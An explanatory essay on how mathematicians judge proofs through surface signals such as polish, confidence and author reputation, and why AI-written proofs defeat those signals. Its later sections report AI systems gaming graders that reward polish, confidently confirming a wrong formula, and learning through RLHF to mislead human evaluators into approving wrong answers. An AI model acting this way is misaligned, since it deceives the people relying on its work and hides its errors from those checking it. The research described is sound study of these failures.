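# Fluent but flawed AI proofs, and why mathematicians' usual ways of spotting errors fail on them

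## How a mathematical proof is checked and accepted

Mathematicians reading a new proof rarely check every line. To help decide which parts to examine closely, they rely partly on signs other than the logic, such as clear writing, a confident tone and emphasis in the right places. AI language models write proofs that show the same signs whether the argument is right or wrong. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that they "will always look convincing".

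How much this matters depends on how mathematicians come to trust a proof, a process that is less mechanical than outsiders tend to think.

### What a written proof leaves out

A proof is a written argument meant to show that a statement follows from accepted facts, detailed enough for a specialist to fill in the rest. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane had a stricter notion, calling a proof rigorous when it is, or could be, written in a formal language as a sequence of inferences from the standard axioms of set theory, each following a stated rule. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, replies that this sets the standard too high, because the proofs in ordinary papers fall well short of it. Hardly any author writes the formal version, so a reader applying Mac Lane's standard has to judge whether one could be written.

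Authors leave out steps partly because their readers already know them. *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1993), an essay by a leading geometer of the time, describes how a graduate student learns this shared knowledge. Every field has theorems and techniques that its members generally accept, and a paper may use them without proof. An author may cite a paper without having read all of it, and some accepted facts have no written source. Thurston was at first "highly suspicious" of this practice, but when he asked about a doubtful fact, people could explain it or send him to someone who could. He also learned that some published theorems were generally known to be false, which an outsider could not have learned from the library.

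Mathematicians also leave out steps because a complete proof would be close to unreadable. The Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, compares an ordinary proof to directions for walking down one street and turning left at another. A fully formal proof is more like an instruction to lift the left foot, move it six inches, then lift the right foot and avoid the pebble. Someone who followed such instructions exactly would arrive without having learned the route.

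Even an ordinary paper greatly expands on the idea behind it. Thurston estimated that one specialist can often explain the solution to a major problem to another in the same subfield in minutes of conversation. The same proof fills an hour's lecture, or a paper of 15 or 20 pages that takes a colleague hours or days to read. Making the proof formally complete would take far more work still. Thurston, who had programmed a good deal, judged that the standard of correctness a computer program must meet to run at all is a couple of orders of magnitude higher than the standard for a valid proof.

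### Gaps and fatal errors

Every proof leaves things out, so a missing step is not in itself a fault. A gap is a step that the text does not justify, whether or not a justification exists. For example, a paper may state without justification that a function is continuous. A specialist may find the reason in a minute, need a week to find it, or discover that the function is not continuous.

A fatal error is a false or missing step that the conclusion depends on and that has no routine repair. Some gaps are therefore fatal errors, but a fatal gap can look exactly like a harmless one. Readers tell them apart by trying to fill in the missing step.

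A fatal error in a proof does not necessarily mean the theorem is false. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on the reliability of published mathematics, points out that flawed proofs of true claims seem to be much more common than flawed proofs of false ones, and takes this as a sign that the error rate of proofs may matter less than one would fear. This is somewhat reassuring about the existing literature, but the evidence comes from human authors, who presumably had other good reasons to believe their theorems before they wrote the proofs.

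### A proof with one bad step

The well-known classroom proof that all horses are the same colour has both a fatal error and a false conclusion. George Pólya set a version of it as an exercise in 1954.

The argument uses induction, a standard method for showing that a statement holds for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards. One first proves the statement for *n* = 1, then proves that whenever it holds for a number *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. Induction is usually pictured as climbing a ladder. The first part puts a climber on the bottom rung, and the second gets the climber from any rung to the next, so the climber can reach every rung. Here is the proof in full.

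*Claim: in any group of* n *horses, all the horses have the same colour.*

1. A group of one horse has only one colour in it, so the claim holds for *n* = 1.
2. Now suppose that the claim holds for every group of *n* horses. Take any group of *n* + 1 horses and number them from 1 to *n* + 1.
3. Leave out the last horse. Horses 1 to *n* remain. They form a group of *n* horses, so they all have the same colour.
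4. Put the last horse back and leave out the first. Horses 2 to *n* + 1 remain. They too form a group of *n* horses, so they all have the same colour.
5. The horses in the middle belong to both groups. The first horse has the same colour as the middle horses, and so does the last, so all *n* + 1 horses have the same colour.
6. The claim holds for *n* = 1, and if it holds for *n* it holds for *n* + 1. By induction it holds for every *n*.

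This proof is hard to fault at normal reading speed. A reader who stops to test line 5 will probably picture a group of, say, five horses. Removing horse 5 leaves horses 1 to 4, which share a colour, and removing horse 1 leaves horses 2 to 5, which also share a colour. Horses 2, 3 and 4 are in both groups, so all five share one colour. This reasoning is correct for five horses, for four, for a million, and for three, where horse 2 alone links the pair 1 and 2 to the pair 2 and 3.

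The argument fails for two horses. Leaving out the second horse leaves horse 1 by itself, and leaving out the first leaves horse 2 by itself. Each one-horse group has a single colour, as lines 3 and 4 require, but no horse belongs to both groups, so nothing connects the colour of horse 1 with the colour of horse 2. Line 5 relies on "the horses in the middle", which don't exist when *n* = 1.

The rest of the proof is sound. Line 1 is true, line 2 only sets up a supposition, and lines 3 and 4 follow from it. Line 6 uses induction correctly, given line 5. Line 5 fails for only one value of *n*. The argument even proves that if any two horses always had the same colour, all horses would. But every later step depends on the step from one horse to two, so without it the proof shows only that one horse has one colour.

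No author could patch this, either. Filling the hole would mean proving that any two horses have the same colour, and that is false.

A spot-checker would very likely pass the proof, since line 5 holds for any group of three or more horses. Readers look for the mistake only because they have seen both brown and white horses and know the conclusion is false. A referee of a research paper doesn't have that help, because the referee doesn't yet know whether the conclusion is true.

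### From preprint to accepted theorem

A new proof usually appears first as a preprint, a paper that its author makes public before any journal has judged it. The author also sends it to a journal, and the editor passes it to one or more referees. A referee is a specialist who judges a proof for a journal (or, in some of the 2026 experiments, for a test). Referees read the paper, ask the author questions through the editor, and advise the journal to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. After publication, other mathematicians go through the result in seminars, cite it and build on it, and some errors are found only then. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) notes that checking a significant result usually takes months.

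This process does not require anyone to verify every inference at any stage. Thurston thought that people are "usually not very good in checking formal correctness of proofs", but quite good at sensing where a proof might be weak. He attributed the reliability of mathematics to specialists who think critically about the ideas and to authors who can supply missing details when asked. Acceptance is in that sense partly social, because a theorem becomes established once the people competent to doubt it no longer do. Their standard is strict, and Thurston stressed that he did not want it weakened, but they hold it as a community and no written rule fully captures it.

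Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows the process both working and nearly failing. Pierre de Fermat asserted in 1637 that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles worked on a proof for seven years in near isolation and announced it in June 1993, at the end of a series of lectures in Cambridge. Newspapers around the world reported that the problem was solved.

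Specialists also believed Wiles's proof. In an essay dated October 1993, Thurston wrote that the experts had quickly decided Wiles was basically correct "on the basis of high-level ideas", long before anyone could check the details. He used the case to illustrate how mathematicians judge proofs in practice, and added that his point would stand however the verification turned out.

Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, worked through the manuscript and sent Wiles requests for clarification. Most such questions have quick answers, but one line of them led Wiles to recognise in September 1993 that a critical part of the argument, which limited the size of a certain group, relied on an incomplete construction. He tried to repair it alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. On 19 September 1994, he saw that the failed method could rescue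 an approach he had given up some years before. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the corrected proof in May 1995 as two papers totalling 129 pages.

The gap in the 1993 manuscript was also a fatal error in the sense used here, because the conclusion did not follow without the missing piece, and the repair was not routine, taking two exceptional number theorists a year. The experts who had trusted the high-level ideas were right about a good deal, since the theorem was true and most of Wiles's work survived, but their confidence gave them no information about the one step that failed. Katz found the problem by asking Wiles for the details of particular steps. This worked because Wiles understood the argument, tried to answer honestly, and noticed that he could not.

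### Language models and Lean in late 2026

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now often write the proofs that need checking. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a problem in optimization theory that had been open for 42 years. It produced one incorrect proof after another, though with some useful steps. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He kept the correct parts, fed them back to ChatGPT, and had a proof within days.

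Progress since then has been very fast. In mid-2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the blogger djbinder (2026), describes how AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. Goldberg reports that some difficult ones took only a single prompt. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude.

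Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English. Lean is a programming language in which a proof can be written so that a small program checks every step. Translating a statement or a proof from ordinary mathematical prose into such a language is called formalization. The release contained hardly any prose, so no referee had to be persuaded by the writing. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of formalized mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

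Many AI proofs are released without a complete formal version that a computer can check. In early October 2026 OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems in a single day. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of them came with such a version, called a Lean certificate. For the other preprints, more than 200 of them, a reader still has to judge at least part of the argument from the prose. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues regard as a normal rate of repair for mathematics at the frontier.

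## The signals mathematicians use to decide how closely to read

Clear writing, a confident tone and the author's record are surface signals, features a reader can judge without checking the logic. Triage means using them to decide whether a proof deserves close reading and where to start. The worry about AI-written proofs assumes that mathematicians triage proofs this way and that doing so serves them well when the author is human. Experiments give fair support to the first assumption, but support for the second comes mostly from experience.

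### Why the signals should work for human authors

An author's record is the most obvious signal. Someone who has published many correct proofs has shown the skill to write another and has a reputation to lose. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, a blog post from January 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson holds that a breakthrough announced by Alexander Razborov, a leading researcher on the limits of computation, deserves more attention from him than the same one announced by a stranger.

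Fluent notation is another signal. People learn a field's notation and conventions mostly by doing its mathematics among others who correct them, so an author who uses them well has probably already made and corrected many mistakes. Clear definitions are also a signal, because clear writing exposes mistakes, and the author is usually the first to see them. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) quotes the algebraic geometer Yuri Manin, who thought that readers worry more when they can't tell what an author means than when they can't tell whether it is right. Manin wrote that flaws are "quite detectable" where the definitions are strict.

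Then there is emphasis. Most of a long proof is routine, and the difficulty tends to sit in one or two steps. An author who has fought through those steps knows where they are and spends pages on them. One who passes over them in a line may not have noticed that they are hard. (The proof that all horses are the same colour gives no warning at the step from one horse to two.)

Famous problems also have a history of attempts that failed at particular points, and sometimes mathematicians have proved that a whole family of methods cannot work. An author who explains how the new argument gets past these obstacles has read the literature and tested the idea against it.

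Stated confidence is a useful signal as long as authors are honest and know their own work. Such authors write "it follows that" for a step they have checked five times, and tend to write "it seems" for one they never quite managed to prove. A commenter on Aaronson's post used a related signal, and was sceptical of any pure mathematics paper that didn't thank an expert or two for looking at a draft.

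Mathematicians can read all these signals quickly, and a person would need a long time to learn to fake them. For example, learning to sound like an algebraic geometer takes years, and people who spend that long usually learn algebraic geometry too.

A signal's usefulness depends on how much more common it is in correct proofs than in wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mathematician receives 100 papers claiming to solve famous problems, and ten are correct. Nine of the ten correct papers discuss the known obstacles, and so do 18 of the 90 wrong ones. If the mathematician reads only those 27 papers, a third of them are correct instead of a tenth, but one correct paper goes unread. If the wrong papers discussed the obstacles as often as the correct ones did, the signal would be useless.

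### Aaronson's ten signs

Aaronson wrote the 2008 post after several people asked for an opinion on a preprint that claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Aaronson replied that reading all such papers would leave no time for anything else, and that this one somehow didn't seem plausible enough. Three commenters said the paper looked good. The author then retracted the claim because of a bug.

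In the post, Aaronson asks how a reader can decide, in ten minutes or less, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He deliberately ignored who wrote the solution, to avoid elitism, and considered only what a reader can infer from the text. Several of his examples concern P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. 3SAT is a logic puzzle central to that question, and 2SAT is a simpler version that computers can solve quickly.

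The table sorts the ten signs by whether they concern the writing or the mathematics. The sorting is not Aaronson's.

| No. | Sign that the claim is wrong | Aaronson's reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| | *Signs in the writing* | |
| 1 | The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics | Catches "at least 60%" of wrong breakthroughs |
| 5 | Hedging creeps in by the end | The abstract promises a proof, and the conclusion has phrases like "seems to work" |
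| 7 | The paper doesn't build on earlier work | Even Wiles relied on predecessors |
| 8 | Standard material takes up a lot of space | Nobody who had settled P versus NP would laboriously define 3SAT |
| 9 | The authors dwell on practical or philosophical consequences | Readers already know why a famous problem matters |
| | *Signs in the mathematics* | |
| 2 | The authors misunderstand the question | They take a technical statement for a claim about psychology |
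| 3 | The approach would prove something stronger, perhaps something false | An argument that 3SAT is hard works equally well for 2SAT |
| 4 | The approach conflicts with a known impossibility result | Aaronson could reject some papers unread, having proved such a result |
| 6 | The paper has technicalities but no new idea | If standard manipulations were enough, someone would have done it |
| 10 | The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Twenty minutes' drive from Boston does not end in Beijing |

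Almost anyone can check for the signs in the writing, and an author can remove most of them in an afternoon without changing the argument, mainly by typesetting the paper in TeX and cutting the philosophy. The seventh sign is a mixed case, because a reader can see at a glance whether a paper has references but has to know the field to tell whether the argument uses them.

The signs in the mathematics also let a reader reject a paper without checking its steps, but they depend on what the reader knows. Aaronson spent four months proving a limit on what quantum computers can do, and could then dismiss papers that claimed to exceed it. An author can't remove that sign by rewriting the paper. Aaronson considers the tenth sign, the Boston one, the hardest to apply, but also the one that decides many cases.

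Two informed readers can apply these signs to the same paper and disagree. *PRIMES is in P*, a celebrated correct paper, gives a fast method for deciding whether a number is prime. In the comments, one reader objected that it fails the sixth, seventh and tenth tests. Aaronson answered that the paper had a big new idea, a reason why nobody had thought of it earlier, and real number theory underneath. A third reader counted its clear writing and skilful use of elementary algebra in its favour.

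False claims to have solved famous problems are common enough to create demand for lists like this one. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) is a blog post that cites Aaronson's tests. It appeared after a claimed proof of the Collatz conjecture had begun to look unsound. The year before, Vinay Deolalikar had released a claimed proof that P and NP differ. According to *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), researchers worked out within days why it failed. One of the two objections was of the third kind in the table, that the approach could not distinguish hard problems from much easier ones. The other was that a particular part of the paper had critical flaws, which Neil Immerman found and no ten-minute test would have revealed.

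Aaronson doesn't offer the list as a proven method. A paper can be right despite failing several tests, or wrong despite passing all ten, and the 60% is an impression, not a count. Aaronson points out that in mathematics the truth comes out sooner or later, so people learn whether their rules of thumb worked. But if everyone rejects a paper unread, nobody finds out whether it was right, so experience will tend to make the signals look more reliable than they are.

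### What mathematicians do when someone watches them read

Aaronson's list is one expert's account of how experts read. Researchers in mathematics education have tried to observe the reading itself.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) studied eight research-active mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States, all of whom had refereed for journals. He gave them short arguments in number theory, which none of them researched, and asked them to think aloud while deciding whether each one was valid. He told them that students had written the first four and that the rest were the kind of argument a mathematician might submit to an expository journal.

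Between them the eight read 225 statements that they could have questioned. They accepted 122, just over half, at once and without comment. They rejected 20 and could not decide about six. In the remaining 77 cases they hesitated and then found a reason to accept the statement. Only 15 of those reasons amounted to a small proof. In 33 cases the mathematician gave an informal explanation, and in 19 the reason was that some examples had worked. One participant came to the claim that 3 raised to any even power, plus 1, leaves remainder 2 on division by 8. The participant worked out that 3² + 1 is 10, said "that seems fine", and read on. (The claim is true, because 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, and so does every power of 9.)

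Even people whose only task was to check a short proof did not seem to verify every inference. Their silence about an inference is weak evidence that they skipped it, though, because many of the statements were elementary and Weber notes that some reasoning may happen without being put into words.

Participants also said how closely they read depended on the subject, though not always in the same way. One analyst relied on intuition in analysis but checked every step in number theory. Another participant worked carefully through papers in their own field but was inclined to believe a printed proof in an unfamiliar one.

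Eye-tracking avoids some of the problems with asking people what they do. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded where 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England looked while judging six short arguments on a screen. The students spent 55% of their time on formulas, and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. They did this especially where the text left out a justification that a line needed, which suggests that they were trying to fill gaps.

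One of the six arguments included, in the fifth of its nine lines, the false statement that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. Every mathematician judged this argument invalid, while nearly half the students accepted it. Experts who check a page of undergraduate mathematics do find the bad line, however smoothly the text reads, so the danger of surface signals is that they can lead an expert to skip the check.

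The recordings also cast doubt on what mathematicians say about their own reading. Weber's participants had said they looked over the structure of a proof before going through the lines. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), who interviewed nine mathematicians about how they read published proofs, also distinguished "zooming in" on single steps from "zooming out" to see how the larger pieces fit together. In the eye-tracking study, however, the mathematicians had used half their reading time, on average, before they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she would normally scan a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so.

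Critics pointed out that those proofs were so short that there was little to skim. For *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) therefore asked ten mathematicians to each choose a research paper they had been meaning to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages. Inglis and Alcock counted readers as skimming if they reached the last third of the paper within the first third of their reading time. None of the ten did this. Yet in a survey by Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber, 92% of mathematicians had agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

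Mathematicians may be wrong about their own habits. Inglis and Alcock also consider the possibility that the ten readers were only skimming throughout. Nobody read for longer than 65 minutes, and a mathematician may need weeks to verify a long paper. If so, going through a paper line by line is the exception, which fits the idea of triage very well. The ten were reading to write a short review, not to find errors, but this may not matter much, because *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between people reading to check a proof and people reading to understand it.

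In either case, mathematicians' accounts of the signals they use deserve some caution, because people who misremember whether they skimmed a page may also be wrong about what made them trust it.

### What an author's name changes

The author's name is the one signal that researchers have isolated in an experiment. For *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos showed mathematicians three arguments online and asked how persuaded they were, from 0 to 100. For each argument, they randomly assigned readers to see the author's name or not.

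In one of the three arguments, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, reasoned informally that the digits of π seem to behave like random digits, so a million sevens in a row should turn up somewhere. Another was a picture that J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated analyst, had offered as the only proof a certain theorem needed. The third was an ordinary formal proof, taken from a textbook in two of the experiments and from the well-known mathematician George Pólya in the other. The figures are average ratings by research mathematicians, first without the author's name and then with it.

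| Argument | 190 mathematicians, UK and Australia | 71 mathematicians, US | 214 mathematicians, Commonwealth and US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal argument (Gowers) | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Formal proof | 82 → 80 | 79 → 79 | 90 → 84 |

A famous name raised the ratings of the informal argument and the picture by 10 to 24 points in all three experiments, even the last, in which readers were told to use only the information in the argument. The name made no reliable difference to the ratings of the formal proofs. The results surprised many of the mathematicians who asked about them afterwards.

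Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain the pattern by saying that an author's name affects readers' judgment only if they still have doubts after reading. The formal proofs were short enough for readers to judge for themselves, which left no such doubts. One participant, commenting on the informal argument, wrote that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence against it. That inference is sensible if the author knows the subject and is honest.

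If this explanation is right, names should matter a great deal when a proof is too long or too hard for the reader to judge, or when time is short. Most refereeing happens under these conditions. The two researchers did not test this prediction, and they say the question remains open for very complex proofs.

Smaller studies suggest that the author's name also affects how readers interpret a gap. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would not check a colleague's proof in the same way as a student's. Four said they were more inclined to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. "There is something about trusting the source," one said, adding that a puzzling step in a colleague's proof was a reason to work harder at understanding it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, tested this directly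 with nine mathematicians and six arguments. Most accepted an argument when they believed a colleague had written it, and were more critical of the same argument when they believed a student had.

Some of that difference has nothing to do with the chance of error. Teachers mark students partly on whether they have shown the required knowledge, and the mathematicians in the 2021 study mentioned course goals and the type of assessment. Still, *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, a review of this research by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, concludes that it is too simple to say that mathematicians become certain of results through deduction alone.

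### Where experts disagree

If mathematicians often disagreed about whether a proof was valid, it would be unclear what a signal of correctness should predict. At first sight, they do disagree. In the 2012 eye-tracking study, the 12 mathematicians split six to six over one argument, and five rejected another that earlier researchers had presented as a model proof. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports substantial disagreement among 109 mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

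Most of these disputes seem to concern gaps rather than fatal errors. One of Weber's student arguments was meant to show that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*. It went straight from 3 dividing *n* times *n* to 3 dividing *n*. All eight mathematicians knew the missing fact, that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. Five called the proof invalid, two called it valid and one declined to say. They disagreed because they couldn't tell whether the student was entitled to assume that fact. Similarly, some of those who rejected arguments in the eye-tracking study objected to the order of the steps or to unstated assumptions.

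Experts agree on more typical proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted a purely visual one. Agreement was above 98% on each of the other three, which were two textbook proofs and one argument from examples. Experts therefore agree fairly consistently on whether a short proof contains a fatal error, so one could in principle test a surface signal against their judgments.

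### Unknown authors and trusted authors

None of these experiments ran that test. They recorded verdicts, ratings and eye movements for arguments the researchers had picked, so they don't show how often clear writing or a good record goes with a correct proof. To find out, someone would have to collect many new proofs and have readers score each signal before anybody checked the logic. The invented example above needed two frequencies, how often the signal appears in right papers and how often in wrong ones, and none of these studies measured either. It seems very likely that most of the signals carry some information about human authors, since otherwise specialists would waste far more time than they do, but how much they carry, and which carry the most, is guesswork.

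Critics have long complained that the signals are unfair to outsiders. The standard example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught mathematician from southern India who wrote to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge about his ideas in 1913. Ramanujan had no record for Hardy to judge him by, but Hardy worked through the letter and invited him to Cambridge, where Ramanujan became one of the great mathematicians of the century. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University imagines receiving such a letter today. She would need to spend hours on every line to find out whether the ideas were brilliant or nonsensical.

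Aaronson had the same case in mind. He feared becoming known as the person who missed "some 21st-century Ramanujan", but the alternative was a lifetime of checking cranks' proofs. Any rule that saves a reader most of the work will now and then discard a correct proof, usually one by someone without a degree, a mentor or a familiar style. This is a serious objection on grounds of fairness, but it doesn't show that the signals are uninformative, because a signal can be nearly always right and still fail in a case like Ramanujan's.

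Journals build some of this triage into their procedures. *Hinging Prejudices and Stereotypes in Mathematics*, a philosophical paper on bias in the field, notes that a mathematics paper typically has a single reviewer, who usually knows the author's name. At the top journals, editors often ask senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" before arranging a full review.

The opposite problem is that trusted authors' mistakes get through. In a later post, *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson recalls admitting to four substantive mathematical errors in his published work, which students and colleagues had pointed out. None overturned a paper's main message, but they were made by an expert in the field who typeset his papers properly and had written the list of warning signs.

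Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields Medalist, drew a harsher conclusion from mistakes in his own work that were discovered only years later. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* quotes him as saying that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail when it is hard to check, looks like arguments known to be correct, and comes from a trusted author. He came to think that mathematicians should have computers verify their proofs.

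## Why good writing stops being evidence when a language model is the author

The trusted authors Voevodsky worried about needed years of mathematics to learn to write like mathematicians, but a language model can write that way even when its argument doesn't work. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, who would "emphasize the wrong things", but that "AI has broken that signal".

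Tao gave a fuller account in an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* (#472, 15 June 2025). According to the transcript, he said that people can spot a bad human proof fairly quickly, because it contains basic mistakes. AI proofs, he said, can look "superficially flawless". Their errors are often subtle, but "when you spot them, they're really stupid", and no human would have made them.

A stupid error can also be subtle if the text around it makes it hard to notice. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of a proof which asserts that all odd numbers are prime. Readers would reject that claim on its own, since 9 is odd and not prime, but the error is much easier to miss in a routine-looking step halfway down a competent-looking page.

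This affects both whether to read a proof and where to start checking it. Referees of human proofs concentrate on the hard steps, because a competent author seldom gets the easy ones wrong. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) describes a model that correctly evaluated some complicated integrals and then dropped factorials from simpler sums. A referee who went straight to the integrals would have found no errors there. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a reader can't assume that their remaining errors are in the hard steps.

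Tao has used the word "smell" for two related things. In the podcast, he meant a mathematician's sense of whether a strategy is promising, which he thought AI lacked. He said AI systems at the time struggled most to notice when they had taken a wrong turn. In the 2026 essay, Klowden and Tao use the word for what an experienced reader picks up from a finished argument before checking any steps, and they cite Aaronson's ten signs as examples of a bad smell. The two are connected because authors who can sense that an approach is hopeless usually abandon it before writing it up.

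### Why a wrong proof can look like a right one

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) explains that a language model is a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Writing a clean sentence this way takes about as much computation for a false lemma as for a true one. When human authors try to explain a flawed argument clearly, they tend to find the flaw. Models can also test and revise their arguments, but how polished their prose is doesn't depend on whether they succeed.

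A language model can likewise master a field's vocabulary with little effort. *IMProofBench* (2025) classifies the errors in models' answers to research-level proof problems. Most models showed general familiarity with the background, even for highly specialized concepts, but logical errors were still the most common kind. Claude Opus 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, made them in 40% of its answers.

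Training can add to the problem. Developers improve a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. Tao pointed out in the podcast that this is easy when a problem has a numerical answer, because a computer can check it. But a long proof in prose needs a grader, and training may involve billions of attempts, far more than people could mark, so an automatic grader is the obvious substitute.

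Such graders can be vulnerable to good presentation. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that ProofGrader, an AI system that scores proofs, tended to reward polished frameworks and technical vocabulary without verifying the conditions that made them valid. In one case, a solution built an elaborate argument about paths but never showed that the paths do not cross, which the proof required. ProofGrader was not lenient overall, as its scores were over a point too high in 10.8% of cases and over a point too low in 12.2%. But a model trained against a grader like this would learn that impressive frameworks score well even when they are invalid.

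Users usually add to the pressure by asking for a complete proof. A mathematician who gets stuck can publish a special case or nothing, but a model has to return something. Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". Kontorovich quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who feels much less motivated to read a paper properly if its author believed only that the contents were "plausible", not that they were true.

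Finally, a model has no career to damage. The company behind it has a reputation, and OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs, but a company's reputation doesn't make the model write "it seems" at the step it failed to establish. In *The AI Research Assistant*, the model gave a wrong formula with complete confidence, then confirmed it when the researchers asked for verification.

### How much polish tells the reader

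Bayes' rule gives the probability that a polished manuscript is correct:

P(correct | polished) = P(polished | correct) × P(correct) / [P(polished | correct) × P(correct) + P(polished | wrong) × P(wrong)]

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(polished | wrong) is the share of wrong manuscripts that are polished. The top of the fraction counts the manuscripts that are both correct and polished, and the bottom counts all the polished ones.

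In this invented example, 30% of manuscripts are correct, whether a human or a language model wrote them. Among human-written manuscripts, 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones are polished. For a language model, those figures are 95% and 90%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 manuscripts from each.

| | Human authors | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 270 | 285 |
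| Wrong and polished | 140 | 630 |
| Share of polished manuscripts that are correct | 66% | 31% |
| Correct but unpolished | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong and unpolished | 560 | 70 |
| Share of unpolished manuscripts that are correct | 5% | 18% |

A reader can set aside the 590 badly written human manuscripts and lose only 30 correct ones. The same rule leaves 915 of the model's manuscripts to read, and knowing that one of these is well written raises the chance that it is correct only from 30% to 31%. Bad writing still suggests that a proof is wrong, but the model writes badly too rarely for the rule to save much reading.

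Polish is 4.5 times as common in correct manuscripts as in wrong ones when humans write them, but only about 1.06 times as common when the model does. Adding more signals of the same kind may not help. If the model produces clean notation and a confident tone almost every time, seeing both gives a reader almost no more reason to trust the proof.

AI proofs could still be reliable. If 95% of the model's manuscripts were correct and the other figures stayed the same, a polished one would be correct about 95% of the time. The model's general accuracy would then give the reader an excellent reason to trust it, and the polish would add almost nothing.

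### Training a model on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing, using reading comprehension and programming tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the first model to score well with the reward model.

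In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one specific to this task and a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they used a simpler reward, given when a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

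The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
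|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval by evaluators | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they were not putting in less effort.

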